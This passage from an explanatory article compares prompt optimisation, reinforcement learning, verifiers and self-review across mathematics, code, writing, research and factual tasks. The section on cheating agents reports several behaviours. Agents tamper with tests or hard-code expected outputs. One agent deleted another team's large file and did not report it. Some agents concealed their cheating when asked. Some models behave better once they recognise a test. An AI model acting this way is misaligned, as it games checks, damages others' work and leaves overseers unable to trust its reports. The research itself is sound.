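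The method also works on models whose weights a developer can't change. Running it for all six tasks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 and raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2. Each later question costs a little more because the improved prompts are longer than the originals.

### How far the GEPA result reaches

GRPO had little training in this comparison. R1-Zero produced 24,000 rollouts in its first 47 updates. Agrawal and colleagues also mostly used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. However, they found a similar gap on a version of HoVer when they trained all the weights.

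In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning for much longer on the same base model. Agrawal is also a joint first author of this paper. The team compared the methods on CodeIO, which involves predicting a program's output, after 1,100 steps, or about 282,000 rollouts.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
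| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Both, in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

With enough training, reinforcement learning clearly overtook GEPA. Alternating the two did best, reaching reinforcement learning's peak accuracy with 51% fewer rollouts on both tasks, counting GEPA's own. The calls that rewrote the prompts cost less than $10 per run. Each CodeIO step took about twice as long, but the method needed a third as many steps. Improving the prompt once and then training with it gave no real benefit on either task, so the gain depended on revising the prompts as the model changed. *P^2O* (2026) also combines GEPA with reinforcement learning and reports beating GRPO by 21.5 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025.

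In the original comparison, GEPA also received text naming the documents a search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that richer feedback could help whether a method changes the prompt or the weights. SDPO, which trains the weights on written feedback, would be a fairer comparison for GEPA. Rollout counts also exclude GEPA's calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

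The model that rewrites the prompt may matter more than GEPA's search procedure. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) repeatedly revise a single prompt, without a pool of candidates, and report matching or beating GEPA with fewer rollouts. The method's advantage grew when a stronger model did the rewriting.

Results on mathematics have been mixed. *p1* (2026) found that GEPA improved a small Qwen model on IFBench but not on AIME. Gao, Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing the differences between prompts with the random variation between answers to the same prompt. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems and answers each once, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 percentage points, so a prompt that is 3 points better is almost impossible to identify. Adding more problems reduces this noise, but different mathematics problems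 favour different prompts, so the prompts' average scores also move closer together.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026). On 250 MATH-500 problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from completing answers in a form the grader could read, while Qwen's came from more correct answers. The new prompt made Qwen respond faster but use more tokens.

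Neither model improved on HotpotQA, the task where GEPA gained most in the original paper. But the original system had to search for articles, and GEPA's prompt directed it to look for what the first search had missed. Giummarra and colleagues instead supplied the relevant paragraphs along with distracting ones, which left less room for a better prompt to help. Their study tested whether GEPA's gains recur, but it didn't include GRPO, so it can't show whether those gains exceed the ones from training.

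Prompts can also accumulate advice that is too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after a second. Much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks, and the 103-line version transferred badly to new ones. The agent had to read those lines every time it used the prompt.

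## Which tasks suit which approach

Four properties of a task do most to determine whether training, outside feedback or reflection suits it.

- **A cheap, reliable verifier.** R1-Zero's training took more than five million judgements, so each one had to cost very little. The judgements also have to be right, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward.
- **An advantage in checking.** Reviewing an answer without outside feedback helps only if the model flags wrong answers more often than right ones.
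- **Some success already.** GRPO learns about a task only from groups in which some rollouts succeed and others fail. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of 16 is mixed with probability $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$. That is about 2% when $p$ is 0.1%, 15% when it is 1% and 81% when it is 10%. It falls back to 15% when $p$ reaches 99%.
- **Repetition.** Training costs the same whether the model goes on to answer ten questions or ten million.

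The table combines these properties. Its boundaries are rules of thumb.

| Outside verifier | Model's own checking | Current success rate | Similar tasks to come | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reliable | Not decisive | Roughly 1% to 99% | Many | Training against the verifier |
| Cheap and reliable | Not decisive | Near zero | Many | Imitating worked solutions, then training against the verifier |
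| Cheap and reliable | Not decisive | Above zero | Few | Sampling several answers and keeping one that passes, or revising with the verifier's feedback |
| Slow or incomplete | Not decisive | Roughly 1% to 99% | Many | Improving the verifier, then training, with separate checks the model never sees |
| None | Better than chance | Right answer is usually the most common | Many | Majority voting, or a short run of training on votes or self-checks |
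| None | Better than chance | Any | Few | Majority voting if a program can match the answers, otherwise a prompted review |
| None | No better than chance | Any | Any | Outside information, or a person's judgement |

Developers can often move a task from one row to another. Writing more tests makes a verifier more complete, and a few worked solutions can raise a model's success rate from near zero, as they did for Llama on Countdown. Many real tasks contain parts that belong in different rows.

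### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as $2a$ and $2b$ and their sum as $2(a+b)$. If the proof had $2ab$ instead, the kernel would reject it, however persuasive the surrounding explanation.

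Such a checker makes it practical to search for solutions that a model finds very rarely. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right and $e$ the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. If it accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)e}$$

| Attempts that are right | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts | Verifier accepts 0.01% | Verifier accepts none |
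|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 100% |

A verifier that mistakenly accepts 1% of wrong answers works well on easy problems. But if the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, the verifier will accept about eleven answers, ten of them wrong. A longer search doesn't help, because it finds more wrong answers that the verifier accepts as well as more right ones. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a longer search with one just makes success more likely.

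Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3 - 5$ equals 0, and a careless translation of a theorem may be false, or easier to prove than the original. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them. People therefore still have to check the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. The training program also has to reject proofs that add new axioms or contain Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

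A model rewarded only for complete, correct proofs learns nothing from a hard theorem it never manages to prove. Breaking the theorem into smaller lemmas lets the model earn rewards before it completes the whole proof. The proof checker Lean also reports which step failed and what remained to be proved, so a model can use this feedback to revise a proof without further training.

Proofs in ordinary prose can't be checked by a proof assistant's kernel, as formal proofs can. DeepSeekMath-V2 did well in competitions without such a kernel, but neural networks graded its proofs during training, and they can make mistakes.

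### Programming and incomplete tests

Tests take little compute to run, but a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 8, 5], [7] and [0, 2, 2]. One common mistake is to start with 0 as the largest number so far and replace it whenever a larger one appears. A program with this mistake passes all three tests, but for [−4, −1] it returns 0 instead of −1.

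Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, two programs are correct, six make this mistake and eight fail in other ways. The table gives GRPO's advantages before and after someone adds the list of negative numbers to the tests.

| Programs | Number | Advantage with three tests | Advantage with the added test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1.00 | +2.65 |
| Start from 0 | 6 | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| Fail in other ways | 8 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

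With three tests, training equally strengthens the correct programs and the faulty ones that pass. If their relative probabilities stay the same, the pass rate rises from 50% towards 100%, but the share of correct programs rises only from 12.5% towards 25%. The pass rate then does not show that three-quarters of the programs contain the same mistake. A fourth test that catches this mistake reverses the reward for the faulty programs.

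An agent that can edit files can pass tests more directly, by changing them or by writing a program that recognises their inputs and returns the expected outputs. Even a correct program may rely on information the agent was not meant to have. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination" when it happens in an evaluation task. Rewarding such a program teaches the agent to look for answers instead of working them out.

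How quickly an answer can be checked also affects whether a task suits reinforcement learning. R1 reached the 96th percentile on Codeforces, where contest problems have quick tests. Repairing a bug in a large code repository can take much longer to evaluate, so R1 had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model was not much better at such tasks than DeepSeek-V3.

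### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of cheating by AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. The table combines figures from both sources.

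| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance.

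These rates measure how finished models behave, but they don't show that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the models also differ in their other training data, size and built-in instructions. A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with weak tests and the other with strong ones, then compare them in the same scenarios. Faisal mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That supports a link between training and cheating, but it does not explain why one company's models cheat more than another's.

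The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cheating in cybersecurity tests by having a language model review each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the reviewer can miss cases. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. The institute concluded that cheating depends largely on the specific training techniques used, including alignment training, and not just on how capable the model is.

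It also found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and that having them check their own work did not catch every case. Reflection is therefore a poor substitute for better tests. When the verifier is weak and self-review is most tempting, the model may approve the shortcut it has just taken.

Text in a model's context can lead it to cheat without any change to its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

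Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem, at 70% compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. So if faulty tests let a cheat pass, a system that stores successful attempts for later use can spread cheating to tasks those tests never covered. Removing a known cheat from the record is safer than leaving it there with a label.

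Measured cheating rates may also be too low if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of one test environment saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still a reason to check a sample of real work, where the prompt doesn't mention a test.

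### Writing and advice

Poems, condolence letters and career advice have no single correct answer to check against. *DeepSeek-R1* describes dependable rewards as difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem. For these tasks, the team relied on human-annotated examples and only a short stage of reinforcement learning.

Parts of a writing task can still have a verifier. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on it and the finished R1 scored 83.3%. Most of that gain came from imitating a few thousand edited examples, since the first version fine-tuned on them already scored 71.7%. The reinforcement learning stage immediately after that added only 0.3 points. For instructions like these, a developer may get most of the benefit from good examples.

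For the rest of the task, one option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose someone asks about a headache that has lasted a week. The rubric might give 3 points for asking about warning signs, 3 for recommending only safe doses, 2 for explaining when to see a doctor and 1 for plain language. A response that meets every criterion except the one about doses earns $6/9$, or about 0.67. GRPO can use that number like any other reward.

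A rubric gives the judge narrower questions than "is this good advice?", which should make its verdicts more consistent. People can also see from the scores which quality a response lacks. But training then rewards any response that meets the written criteria, whether or not it helps the reader. A response that asks about 30 warning signs earns the same 3 points as one that asks only about the two urgent ones, though a frightened reader may miss the urgent ones in the longer list. Adding a criterion for brevity fixes this problem, but others will remain.

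A model judge can replace or supplement the rubric, as in DeepSeek-V4, where the same model writes and judges. The judge's preferences then become part of the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at writing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and the same model has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Both can be true, since a model can obey every explicit rule and still write for the grader rather than the user.

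When a model is trained on a judge's scores, developers can check whether those scores still match human preferences by having people compare responses from several points in training without knowing which is which. If the scores keep rising after people stop preferring the newer responses, further training on that judge is no longer useful. People are too slow to score every rollout, but a few hundred comparisons can show when to stop.

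Reflection is more competitive in writing tasks than in mathematics, since people preferred Self-Refine's revised replies even to several fresh attempts. It works best when the model checks for something specific, such as a missing requirement. However, putting that requirement in the first prompt takes less computation and worked better in a test where the text had to include 20 to 30 given concepts.

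### Research judgement

The choice of a research project is harder to check than a piece of writing, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) separates such choices from tasks with an easily checked numerical result, such as making a model's safeguards harder to bypass. The numerical tasks suit training and automated search, though people still have to decide which number is worth improving.

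*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

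The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%, based on comparing the labels with scores from the pair of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. A stricter comparison, using only cases where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The models' scores have a margin of error of about 10 points, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

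Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If the overall 60% includes those pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happens because models put too much weight on how directly each proposal answers the shared question.

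A judge's systematic errors matter more for training than random ones, because extra comparisons average out random errors but only teach the model to repeat systematic ones. If a judge picks the better proposal with probability $q$, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average difference in reward between the better and the worse proposal is $d = 2q - 1$. This difference is 0.54 for a judge that is right 77% of the time and 0.20 for one that is right 60% of the time. With random errors, the number of comparisons needed for a given precision is proportional to $(1-d^2)/d^2$, so the weaker judge needs about ten times as many.

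The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the 92 pairs are unusually clear cases. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the preferred project would have worked.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses later research as its standard, comparing papers published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote after reading the literature up to 2025. The models chose similar topics and general methods to the researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. In a blind review by experts, the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This standard could penalise a good idea that nobody pursued,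 but the proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings.

For ordinary professional work, a person's review is still the most reliable outside feedback available, and a model's opinion of its own draft does not replace it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

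### Factual recall

Training on mathematics can teach a model a method that works on new problems. A developer could also train on questions of fact, since they often have an answer key, but rewarding a model for naming the winner of one match does little to help it name the winner of another, because the two answers are unrelated. An isolated fact has to be in the model's weights already or come from somewhere else.

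R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 but, without a search tool, answered only 30.1% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. R1-Zero had scored 30.3%, and no later training stage raised that. OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions to be hard for GPT-4, which partly explains the low score. R1 scored 82.5% on FRAMES, which supplies long source texts with its questions. The two sets ask different questions, but the scores are consistent with R1 being better at using facts than at recalling them.

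A model that rereads its own answer can catch a slip or a contradiction, but it needs an outside source, such as search, to supply a fact it lacks. In CRITIC's tests, search provided most of the gain on AmbigNQ. When the Qwen-2 models filtered their own answers to factual questions, accuracy barely changed.

Search can return an outdated page or an article about a different person with the same name. A model may still need to compare sources and notice when they disagree. Reflection can help with this, since the search results give the model new material to review.

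Training can improve how a model searches. A verifier can reward the model for reaching the right answer with a search tool, and habits such as trying a more precise query can carry over to facts not in the training questions. R1 could not use tools, but its team expected this to be easy to fix because suitable training environments are not hard to build.

### One-off problems and hosted models

A person with a single problem rarely has reason to train a model. Many of the strongest models are available only through a website or an API, so users cannot change the weights. They can still run a program's tests, search for a disputed fact or ask an expert, and add what they learn to the model's context.

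If there is no outside source to consult, the next choice is to sample several answers and take the most common. This suits a puzzle with a numerical answer but not a speech, a plan for a family gathering or an explanation of a difficult poem, because a program cannot tally such answers to find the most common one. These tasks often lack an outside source too. If the user also cannot judge the result, the only ways left to improve it are reflection, a better prompt or starting again.

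*DeepSeek-R1* reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. When asking a model to review its answer, a neutral question about whether the answer is the most suitable one does less damage than an instruction to find problems. Keeping the first version is also useful, since a revision can introduce mistakes.

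An extra review costs a few cents at the prices used earlier, so it may be worth it for an important letter even if the chance of catching an error is small. For a medical or legal decision, a model finding no errors in its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, and the money is better spent on an outside source that could show the answer is wrong.
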